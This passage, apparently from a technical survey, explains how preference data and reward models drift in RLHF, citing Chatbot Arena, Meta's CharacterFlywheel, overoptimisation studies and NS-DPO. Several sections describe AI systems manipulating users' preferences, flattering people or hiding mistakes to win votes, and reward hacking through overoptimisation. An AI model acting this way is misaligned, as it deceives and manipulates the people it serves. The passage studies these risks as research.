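Across the whole site, the share barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Voters' standards rose about as fast as the models improved, and a typical model from the last month would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from the first.

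The table gives the monthly change in percentage points for votes on the same pair.

| Vote | Whole period | 2024 only |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer is better | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, among votes with a winner | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Voters rejected both answers more often, but when they picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often as before. This result is most reliable for 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by up to 9 points and then partly recovered, but those figures come from few votes and a small set of early models.

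### Other explanations for the harsher votes

Even with the models fixed, the prompts may have changed, since visitors write their own and may have learned to ask harder questions. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of conversations, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. For easy English prompts with no follow-up questions, it was 1.30. The data do not include the text of the prompts, so the researchers could not compare votes on identical ones. In the closest available comparison, which used a set of frequently repeated prompts, the rise was 1.61 points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

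The site may also have run the same model differently, for example with a lower limit on the length of answers. For models whose answers stayed about the same length, the rise was 1.16 points a month. Changes to the voting page could also explain the rise, but between those changes it was still at least 1.03 points.

A change in who voted does not seem to explain the result either. Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the same voter's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also stricter from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each additional month. But the site identifies voters by network address, so everyone at a university could count as one voter, and one person could count as two at home and at work. Some of the rise attributed to a single voter could therefore come from different people voting at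 the same address.

The most likely explanation is still that voters' standards rose, though the votes do not show why. Experience with better models may have raised them, but model quality rose so steadily that anything else that grew over the same months would fit equally well. Voters were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, so if experience matters, its effect probably builds up slowly. Voters may also have become better at spotting mistakes, which would produce the same votes as a higher standard.

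The data end in August 2024. The increase of about 21 points a year could not have continued for long, so it is a poor guide to how strict voters are in 2026.

### Why ratings may age faster than comparisons

To rate a single answer as good or bad, a person has to compare it with a standard they remember, but they can choose between two answers just by comparing them. Suppose two answers have qualities of 6 and 4. Someone who expects at least 5 will choose the first. If they later expect at least 7, they will consider both answers bad but still choose the first.

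The usual formula for training a reward model has the same property. If the model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses score 2 and 1, the probability that the first is preferred is 73%. If a stricter standard lowers both scores by one point, the probability stays at 73% because the difference is the same. The drift on Chatbot Arena would therefore do most harm to systems that learn from ratings, such as thumbs up or down. Lambert says in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on post-training, that almost all developers train on comparisons and keep ratings as secondary data.

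The shift cancels out only if it is the same for both answers. If people grow tired of long answers, the long answer's score falls and the short one's does not, so old comparisons go out of date too. The Arena result does not rule this out, because the more long-winded model may be the stronger one in some pairs and the weaker one in others, and then a change in taste would leave the average unchanged. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their average could hide opposite changes in individual pairs.

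They also show how to correct ratings for a shift shared across models. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could do the same by including some old answers in every new batch of ratings. The corrected rating helps check whether a model has got worse, but the uncorrected rating better measures whether users are satisfied now.

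### Moral choices repeated over two weeks

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues followed individuals more closely by asking them which of two invented patients should get a kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, with at most three days between sessions. The patients differed in eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained and number of dependent children. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the details shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

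On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient. The 20% is higher than it looks, because even someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their usual answer only 34–38% of the time. The usual answer is whichever one a person gave more often, so it always makes up at least half of their answers.

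To look for drift, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. For each person, they then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random choices. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree less, but the correlation was only −0.12, so the time between sessions explains about 1% of the variation in agreement.

Keswani and colleagues also divided people into a more stable and a less stable half, once by their repeated answers and once by their session models. Both methods put the same 153 people in the less stable half and the same 147 in the more stable half. AI models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group than for the more stable group. For a language model trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points. Noise could explain these differences, since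 no model can predict random choices. But for the less stable people, errors also became more frequent as they made more choices after the training session. This happened for three of the four sessions tested and is a sign of drift.

The study lasted about two weeks, and the participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices. It is good evidence of how inconsistent people are from day to day, but it cannot show how much moral views change over the years that preference data may be in use.

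### Reviews written years apart

*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared Amazon reviews by the same customer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts have the same numerical representation and near 0 when they are unrelated. Average similarity was 0.488 for reviews less than a week apart, 0.460 for those one to three months apart and 0.438 for those more than two years apart.

More than half of this decline happened within three months, which seems fast for a change in taste. Some of the early decline probably reflects what people were buying, since someone who buys a tent and a sleeping bag in the same week will write two similar reviews.

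In a second, more informative test, Xie and colleagues gave a language model some of a customer's earlier reviews and measured how well it predicted later ones. The most recent reviews helped most, and the oldest helped only a little over a third as much. When they repeated the test with abstracts of research papers, predictions based on an author's oldest abstracts were slightly worse than predictions made with no history. Old records of what a person writes therefore become less useful, but this is only indirect evidence about which of two chatbot answers the person would choose.

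### Which preference to follow

When someone's preference changes, a developer has to decide which version the system should follow. Keswani and colleagues argue that this depends on why it changed. In their study, the people who repeated their answers most consistently relied on fewer details about the patients in later sessions. If they were getting tired, their earlier answers are the better guide, because they were still considering all the information. If practice had shown them what they cared about, the later answers are better. The recorded choices look the same in both cases, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. Giving recent answers more weight makes sense after a real change of mind but wastes good data if the differences are noise.

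A person's considered preference, the one they would hold after reflection or experience, may differ from both recorded answers. Asking again later is one way to get closer to it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) found that people often revised their first ratings of a model's answers, especially for accuracy and relevance, after acting on those answers. Someone might like a confident recipe at first and rate it lower after the cake fails to rise. Their taste in answers hasn't changed, but they know more about the recipe.

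*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a compromise proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, which gives some weight to the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. A developer would still have to choose the weights and could not survey people's future selves.

### Preferences that the system itself changes

The choice is harder when the system has influenced the preference. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Some time later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can respect her earlier plan or her present wish. But if its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have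 learned to soothe her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well.

Carroll and colleagues model the reward for an action as depending on the person's state of mind, which the system can change. They then compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment should count.

| Judgment that counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to satisfy |
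| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person's at the start | Can lock people into old preferences |
| The one they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on it |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves the system with nothing to do |
| The person's now, ignoring all later effects | Still allows quick manipulation, such as clickbait |
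| One that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every judgment the person could come to hold, all of which must favour the system over inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Another of their examples shows how the first three rules go wrong. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if he came to believe in them he would want to see more. He would score the first one −100 points and, once converted, each later one +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that counts his judgment at each moment will convert him. Counting only his judgment at the end gives the system an even stronger incentive to convert him, because the first step then scores +100 as well. Counting his judgment at the start protects him, unless he already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer records it. In that case the system will keep him a believer, and will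 try to convert him again if he changes his mind.

Carroll and colleagues liken the usual training on human votes to the rule that counts a person's judgment at the end, because people vote after reading an answer. A model can therefore win votes by flattering people or hiding its mistakes. Collecting new votes may not help, because people the system has already influenced may vote for what it already does. The new votes would then seem to confirm that the old reward model was still correct.

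Carroll and colleagues found no rule that works in every case. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### A model of changing social norms

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind examine what happens when an assistant with an outdated record of its user's values also influences the user. In their mathematical model, the assistant updates its record with the same kind of weighted average that some systems use for face templates, with λ as the weight of the user's current values.

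At each step, the user's values move a fraction *w* of the way towards those that suit the society they live in. The assistant pulls them a fraction α of the way back towards its record. If society changes at a steady speed, a single user ends up behind it by

lag in steps = (α + λ) / (λ × *w*)

With the paper's default values (λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and α = 0.1), the user is 40 steps behind. If the assistant learns faster (λ = 0.5), the lag is 24 steps. Without the assistant's influence (α = 0), it is 20 steps.

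The user may not notice the problem. The assistant's record trails the user by only 1/λ steps (10 by default), however strongly the assistant influences them. In the model, people stop using an assistant that no longer matches their values, but this one still matches fairly well, so they keep using it while they and the assistant fall further behind society. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

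These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions that the assistant can only pull people towards their past and that people are better off when their values suit their society. Under these assumptions, less influence is always better. Tomašev and colleagues note, however, that resisting society can be a moral necessity. They also use no data from real users, so the model shows how an outdated record could hold people back but not how often it does.

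The proposed remedy is for the assistant to reduce its influence and learn faster whenever the user's values are far from those that suit their society. A real assistant can't directly measure that distance. An assistant that learns faster, with a high λ, also records a passing mood as readily as a lasting change of mind.

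## How reward models fall behind the models they train

A reward model can become less accurate even if nobody's preferences change, because training a policy on its scores changes the answers it has to score.

### The training loop

Developers often use people's preferences to train a policy in rounds. In each round, people compare pairs of answers from the current policy, a reward model learns from their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The next round starts with answers from the new policy.

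The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, is the usual formula for turning the difference between two scores into the probability of a choice. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by reducing a loss equal to −ln(probability of the choice) for each one. If someone preferred A but the reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.5, the formula gives that choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the two scores, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. Once A leads by 3 points, the loss is only 0.05 and the choice has little further effect on training.

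When they train the policy, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

training reward = r(answer) − β × ln(probability of the answer now / probability at the start)

The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far a policy has moved. If a policy used to write two answers equally often and now writes one of them 90% of the time, its KL divergence from the original policy is 0.37.

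### Two kinds of lag

A reward model falls behind when people's preferences change, as the standards of Chatbot Arena voters apparently did. It also falls behind when the policy starts to write answers unlike those in the comparisons the reward model was trained on.

Suppose the first policy writes answers of 50 to 200 words, and people comparing two of them usually choose the longer one because it leaves less out. A reward model can fit these choices by adding points for every extra word. The policy then learns to write 600-word answers, which get the highest scores even though people would have disliked them from the beginning. The recorded choices still match people's preferences, but they don't include any answers that long.

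A reward model can fall behind because people's preferences have changed or because the policy now writes different kinds of answers. These correspond to concept shift and covariate shift in medical models. The recorded choices are out of date only if preferences have changed. If only the policy has changed, they are still accurate but cover too few of the answers it now writes. A developer can check by showing people the old pairs of answers again. If people choose differently more often than noise would explain, their preferences have changed. If they choose as before but often disagree with the reward model about new answers, the policy has moved beyond what the reward model learned.

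Preferences usually take months or years to change, but a policy can move far enough within one training run to make its reward model inaccurate. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows this with a toy policy that picks points on a two-dimensional map. The true reward at each point never changed. The reward model was accurate around the policy's starting position, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away. The true reward the policy earned rose at first and then fell.

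### Monthly batches at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta ran this loop for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies by how engaging they were. For the static data, they judged the last reply in a finished conversation. For the interactive data, they chatted with the character and judged its replies as they went.

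The table shows four reward models from late 2024, each trained on all the comparisons up to a given date. Each cell gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the annotator's choice higher, first for static and then for interactive data. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on data up to | Batch of 23 September | Batch of 18 October | Batch of 18 November | Batch of 29 December |
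|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

The reward models were about 55–62% accurate on static data and 50–55% accurate on interactive data from batches later than their training data. Adding a batch to the training data sharply raised accuracy on that batch. For the December batch, the last update raised accuracy from 61.9% to 74.2% on static data and from 54.6% to 66.9% on interactive data.

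Changed preferences probably don't explain most of this. The September reward model lost 15 points on static data within 25 days, then did no worse on a batch collected 97 days after its own. A gradual change in taste would produce a smaller loss at first and a larger one later. Training on newer choices also didn't lower accuracy on the September batch, though it might have if annotators had started to judge the same kind of reply differently. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant. Because the annotators were following Meta's guidelines, the table is a poor test of whether users' tastes changed.

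Meta released a new version of the policy on 30 September, 25 October and 25 November, so one release fell between each batch and the next. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the newest version's conversations and the other on prompts from older versions' conversations. Among users who engaged at all, engagement was 10.6% higher with the copy trained on the newer prompts. However, changes in the policy probably don't fully explain the table, because on static data the September reward model did no worse after three releases than after one.

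The reward models may also have learned features specific to each batch, such as its characters, topics or annotators. That would explain why accuracy on a batch jumped when that batch was added to the training data, and why newer data did little to improve accuracy on older batches. The paper states that Meta kept the conversations for some other tests separate from training, but not whether it did so for the tests in this table. If some test pairs were also in the training data, memorisation would explain part of the jump.

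Disagreement between annotators makes the low scores look worse than they are. When three annotators judged each pair in another set, newly trained reward models agreed with one randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time and with unanimous verdicts about 71% of the time. A score of 57% on a new batch may be close to the highest possible with such noisy labels. But the same noise makes the jump to 74% harder to explain, unless the models learned some batch-specific features or the monthly batches had cleaner labels.

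The table shows that a reward model can be little better than guessing on comparisons collected a month later, but it doesn't separate the accuracy lost to changes in the policy from the accuracy lost to unfamiliar data. Meta could have separated them by asking new annotators to judge new pairs written by an old version of the policy.

### When higher scores mean worse answers

A policy that keeps training on an inaccurate reward model can get higher scores while its answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on labels from the gold model, optimised policies against those reward models, and checked the results with the gold model.

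According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and later levelled off or fell. The gold model's preferences never changed, so preference drift can't have caused the decline.

Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence from the starting policy both to improve the answers and to overoptimise. Larger policies gained less from the training but overoptimised about as much as smaller ones. In that experiment, a KL penalty could limit how far the policy moved, but at a given KL divergence it raised only the score from the reward model used in training and did not measurably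 improve the gold score.

Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy can usefully move with a given number of comparisons. In their simplified model, the average improvement in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*))

where σ is the spread in quality between answers, *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. With σ = 1, *p* = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3, so the improvement can't exceed 3.3. Allowing a KL divergence above 5.3 doesn't raise this limit and adds to the risk of overoptimisation. With a million comparisons, the limit is 4.5. A hundred times as many comparisons therefore raises it by only about a third.

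A test of the formula used 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The best improvement grew slowly, as predicted, but the data barely distinguished the square root of the logarithm from the plain logarithm. The test selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and no people took part.

Version 12 of Meta's model is a likely case of overoptimisation in a real product. To compare a new version with the previous one, Meta measures how often its reward model gives the new version's reply the higher score. On prompts from users, version 12 won 70.7% of these comparisons, the highest share of any version. On prompts from internal testers, it won only 43.7%. In a week-long test with users, it barely changed how many people engaged and reduced how much they engaged by 2.9%.

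Nie and colleagues concluded that a new version should win no more than 65% of the comparisons, ideally about 60%. Their results don't support such a precise limit. Version 14 won 68.1% on user prompts and produced the largest rise in the number of people engaging (8.8%), while version 11 won 66.5% and also did well. A large gap in win rates between the two sets of prompts may be a better warning. The gap was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11, though one clear failure isn't enough to establish a reliable rule.

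### Retraining in rounds

Collecting new human comparisons is the most direct remedy for both kinds of lag. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how to do this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated new pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared them in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

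| What they varied | Options | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Newest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything | Everything |
| Reward model that trains the policy | Newest; average or lowest score from all of them; one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
| Where the policy starts each round | Previous round's policy; a blend of earlier policies; the original | The original |

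Every way of combining comparisons helped when each round restarted from the original policy. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Using every comparison worked best, but by the fourth round it took four times as much data as using only the newest. A fixed-size sample of old and new comparisons is a fairer test of the old ones, and it did slightly better than the same amount of new data. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, combining the scores from all rounds worked almost as well as using all the comparisons.

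A policy that had already overoptimised was hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new data. Blending policies gave steady improvement on average but didn't fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy avoids the problem but discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds.

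The gold model was fixed, so old comparisons could not become wrong. The experiment therefore supports keeping them when only the policy has changed. If people's preferences have changed too, a developer may need to give older comparisons less weight.

### Keeping up without new votes

New comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have also tried to update reward models without them. These methods can help when the policy has changed, but they can't detect that people have changed their minds because they use no new information about people.

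Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, started from a symptom. They took 1,000 prompts, had the policy answer each one twice, and measured the difference between the two scores. As training went on, these differences became less varied, which the researchers took as a sign that the reward model could no longer tell the answers apart. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Score several answers that the current policy has written to the same prompt.
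2. Temporarily adjust the reward model to spread those scores further apart.
3. With this adjusted version, calculate how the old human comparisons would change the reward model.
4. Apply that change to the original, unadjusted reward model.

So the reward model learns most from old comparisons that also help it separate the new answers. On harmlessness, human judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to those of the policy before reinforcement learning in 48% of cases after one round, 63% after two and 72% after three, but 68% after four. Results for helpfulness also peaked in the third round, and those for summaries in the fourth. Each figure is based on 100 prompts, so the 4-point drop could be chance, but GPT-4's judgments peaked in the same rounds.

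The method assumes that the old preferences still hold and that a wider spread of scores is better. But a reward model can give widely spread scores and still rank answers in the wrong order. Training can also make a policy's answers more alike, in which case their scores should be close together. Dou and colleagues still needed people or GPT-4 to tell them when to stop.

Off-policy correction, the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose, gives more weight to old comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to write. The weight of a comparison is

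(probability of A now × probability of B now) / (probability of A at the start × probability of B at the start)

If the current policy is twice as likely as the original to write answer A and three times as likely to write answer B, the comparison between them counts six times. A small reward model can't be accurate about every kind of answer, so the weights help by making training favor accuracy on the kind the current policy writes. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with the exact weights, the reward model approaches the best one possible for the current policy as the number of comparisons grows. Without the weights, it may not do so even with unlimited comparisons from the original policy.

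The proof assumes that people's preferences haven't changed, so the probability of their choice cancels out of the weight. The developer must also know how likely the original policy was to write each answer. In practice, the old data must contain enough answers of the kind the policy now writes, because weighting can't replace missing examples.

The exact weights are also unstable for long answers. If each of 100 words in both answers becomes 5% more likely, the comparison gets a weight of about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 17,000 into about 1.01, and also limited them further. In their main summarisation test, the gold model rated the policy's summaries above reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training.

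Weights this close to 1 may explain little of that gain. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate single-run comparison, ordinary training scored 59.6%, changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so most of the improvement was possible without changing the reward model. The remaining 4 points could partly be chance, since results in the main test typically varied by 2 to 3 points between runs.

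In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the reward model learn from its own scores. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output that predicts the average score for a prompt. Suppose this prediction is 2.0 and the policy writes three answers that score 3.5, 2.1 and 0.8. SAVE treats the first as good and the last as bad. Early in training, it would discard the middle one because its score is too close to the prediction. It then adjusts the reward model to score the good answer higher and the bad one lower, and trains the policy with the updated scores.

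Updating the reward model raised its average accuracy on six tests from 76.0% to 77.3% with one policy and to 76.7% with another. Further training on a fixed set of comparisons reached 76.4%. With the second policy, accuracy on PPE Preference, a test of agreement with people's preferences, fell from 68.4% to 67.5%. All six tests use fixed sets of answers, so they don't directly measure whether the reward model keeps up with a changing policy. Policies trained with the updated reward model did somewhat better than those trained with the original, which is more relevant evidence, but their answers were judged by another language model rather than by people.

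SAVE assumes that the reward model already correctly identifies which new answers are better than average. It has the same weakness as a face recognition system that updates a template with every picture it accepts. If the reward model wrongly scores a flattering answer above average, the update raises that score further, and the policy learns to flatter more. Discarding answers that score close to the average removes uncertain judgments, but a flattering answer that scores far above average is still used in the update.

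## Giving less weight to old preference data

When people's preferences change, some old comparisons become wrong, but discarding them all may leave the developer with too little data. A compromise is to give each comparison less weight as it gets older. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method.

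### Training without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on people's choices. Its goal is the same as before: a high reward, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy. For any given reward, the policy that best meets this goal has a simple form:

probability now = probability at the start × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

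reward = β × ln(probability now / probability at the start) + β × ln Z

The policy's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer. Nobody can calculate Z, because there are too many possible answers, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels out:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln ratio of A − ln ratio of B)))

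Each ratio is the answer's probability now divided by its probability at the start. The loss is again −ln(probability of the recorded choice), but reducing it changes the policy itself. Suppose β is 0.1 and someone preferred A to B. At the start, both ratios are 1, so the choice has a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.69. Once the policy is ten times as likely to write A and a tenth as likely to write B, the probability rises to 61% and the loss falls to 0.49.

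DPO gives every comparison the same weight, whatever its date. Suppose people judge the same pair of answers for 100 weeks, and everyone chooses A for the first 80 weeks and B for the last 20. The total loss is lowest when the formula gives A an 80% probability of being preferred, even though everyone now prefers B.

### Discounting by date

Son and colleagues let the reward depend on time, so the chance that someone chooses A over B at step *t* depends on the rewards at that step. The developer wants the reward at the present step, *T*, but all the comparisons are older. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) fits the present reward to all of them, and multiplies the loss for each comparison by

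γ^(*T* − *t* − 1)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the method turns into ordinary DPO.

In the example, *T* is 101. With a γ of 0.95 and the same number of comparisons every week, the newest comparisons have a weight of 1, those from 14 weeks earlier about 0.5, and the oldest about 0.006. Together, the 100 weeks count as much as about 20 weeks at full weight. The votes for B make up 20% of the data but about 65% of the weight, so the loss is now lowest when B has a probability of about 65%.

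The table shows how much weight the new preferences get for other values of γ and other dates of change.

| Preferences change at step | Share of the data | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 62% | 93% | 99% |
| 66 | 35% | 47% | 84% | 97% |
| 81 | 20% | 29% | 65% | 88% |

The discount applies per step, so how quickly a comparison loses weight depends on the length of a step. With a discount factor of 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about three months if a step is a week, and in just over a year if a step is a month.

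A sliding window is a simpler alternative that keeps the last few steps at full weight and drops everything older. In the example, a 20-week window would contain only votes for B. But if people had changed their minds ten weeks ago, half the window would be out of date, and if they had never changed their minds, the developer would have needlessly thrown away 80% of the data.

Son and colleagues compared the two methods in a small simulation with 20 comparisons per step. The true preferences stayed fixed until step 33, changed gradually until step 66, and stayed fixed again until step 100. Ordinary DPO did worst. A 33-step window eventually matched NS-DPO but took more training, and a 10-step window reached similar results even more slowly. Windows that extended back into the period of change did worse. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 80% for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.97, so it needed less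 careful tuning.

However, the choice of γ probably mattered less in this simulation than it would have if preferences had still been changing at step 100. Preferences had been stable for the last 34 steps, and even a γ of 0.97 puts about two thirds of the weight on those steps.

### The drift budget

When γ is high, old choices pull the policy towards preferences people no longer have, an effect Son and colleagues call tracking error. Lowering γ reduces this error, but the policy then depends on fewer comparisons, so chance affects it more.

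Their main theorem limits the regret, which is the difference in average reward, judged by present preferences, between the best possible policy and the trained one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is with high probability at most

*d* × √*B* / *n*^(1/4)

Here *n* is the number of comparisons and *d* is the number of features that describe an answer. *B* is the drift budget, an upper limit on how far the true preferences move, summed over all steps. One sudden jump can use as much of the budget as many small movements, so the theorem does not require any particular pattern of change.

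The limit doubles if the drift budget *B* is four times as large, and halves if the number of comparisons *n* is 16 times as large. When preferences never change, standard methods need only four times as many comparisons to halve their limit. The theorem assumes that each step contributes a similar number of comparisons, so *n* grows only as the record gets longer. If preferences keep changing at a steady speed, *B* grows too, and the limit no longer shrinks.

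The proof uses this discount:

γ = 1 − √(*B* / (*d* × *T*))

In the simulation, eight numbers defined the true preferences and moved a total distance of about 3.14, so the formula gives a γ of about 0.94. With four times as much drift, it would give about 0.88. Son and colleagues could calculate this because they created the drift themselves. A developer with real votes doesn't know *B* and would have to measure how much preferences had changed before knowing how much to discount old votes.

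The theorem also covers a simpler kind of policy than a language model. It assumes that the policy scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, and that the starting policy already produces a wide enough range of answers.

### Tests on Llama 2

To test NS-DPO on a language model, Son and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, on comparisons spread over 100 time steps. They then measured its accuracy on new pairs of answers, using the preferences of step 101. Accuracy was the share of pairs in which the model's implied reward was higher for the preferred answer, so guessing would give 50%.

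One test used real survey answers from different countries. The preferences matched those of the United States for the first 33 steps, shifted gradually, and matched those of Germany, Japan or Brazil for the last 33. With a γ of 0.95, NS-DPO scored above 60% for all three countries, while ordinary DPO scored around 55%. The researchers drew the training labels at random from the survey percentages. If they drew the test labels the same way, even a perfect model would have scored well below 100%.

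In another test, the source of the preferences switched suddenly from one reward model to another at step 51, 66 or 81. The researchers also varied the share of training pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, from half to all of them. When the reward models disagreed on no more than 70% of pairs, NS-DPO and ordinary DPO did about equally well. When they disagreed on nearly all pairs and the switch came late, NS-DPO was ahead by up to 20 percentage points. This fits the example, in which a change at step 81 leaves ordinary DPO with four old choices for every new one.

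A third test switched from a reward for helpfulness to a reward for safety. NS-DPO again did better, and its lead was larger when the switch was more recent. But the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch. For a switch at step 81, their formula gives a γ of about 0.76, which puts more than 99% of the weight on the new preferences. Developers would rarely know the date of such a switch, and if they did, they could drop the older comparisons. When the change was gradual, NS-DPO still beat ordinary DPO by more than 10 points, though the size of the lead depended on γ.

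Son and colleagues also tried writing the time step into each prompt, so that ordinary DPO could learn how preferences depended on the date, but this made little difference in the survey test. This was possibly because step 101 never appeared in training, so the model had to extrapolate from earlier step numbers. *ChronoCulture* (2026) found a related weakness when models predicted survey opinions for two periods. Even when real opinions had clearly changed, both predictions usually resembled the same period. Llama-3.3-70B was close to the real answers for both periods in 65% of cases where opinions had been stable, but in only 12% of those with the largest changes.

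### The cost in noise

Discounting makes the result depend more on chance, because a few recent votes count for much more than the rest. For a weighted average, the usual measure of this is

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With a γ of 0.95, 100 steps are about as informative as 39 equally weighted ones. Suppose a constant 55% of people prefer short answers, and ten people vote at each step. Without discounting, the 1,000 votes would favour long answers by chance about once in 1,300 tries. This would happen about once in 40 tries with a γ of 0.95, and about once in 12 with a γ of 0.9.

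NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO in a test without drift. This is reassuring for large datasets, since the test used 10,000 comparisons, which still count as about 3,900 after discounting. A developer with only a few hundred votes from one group of users could be left with too few.

A developer who mistakes random inconsistency for drift and gives old data even less weight makes the problem worse. For such inconsistency, Keswani and colleagues suggest training methods designed for noisy labels.

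### When only some preferences change

Weighting preferences by age also works poorly when only some of them have changed. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones may care as much as ever about accuracy. NS-DPO gives that person's oldest choices a weight of 0.006 whether they were about length or accuracy.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes forgetting old preference data only where predictions have started to fail. The system uses a small reward model to choose one of several ready-made answers for a user, and receives only the user's rating of that answer. It tracks how certain it is about different combinations of features. If a rating is further from the prediction than usual for that user, the system becomes less certain about the features of that answer and more likely to try similar answers again. Its certainty about unrelated features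 stays the same.

The argument for forgetting only in the directions that have changed is that forgetting everywhere adds unnecessary uncertainty. If *s* out of *d* directions have changed and the system is about equally certain in all *d*, forgetting everywhere adds *d*/*s* times as much uncertainty as necessary. If five out of 128 directions have changed, it adds about 25 times as much.

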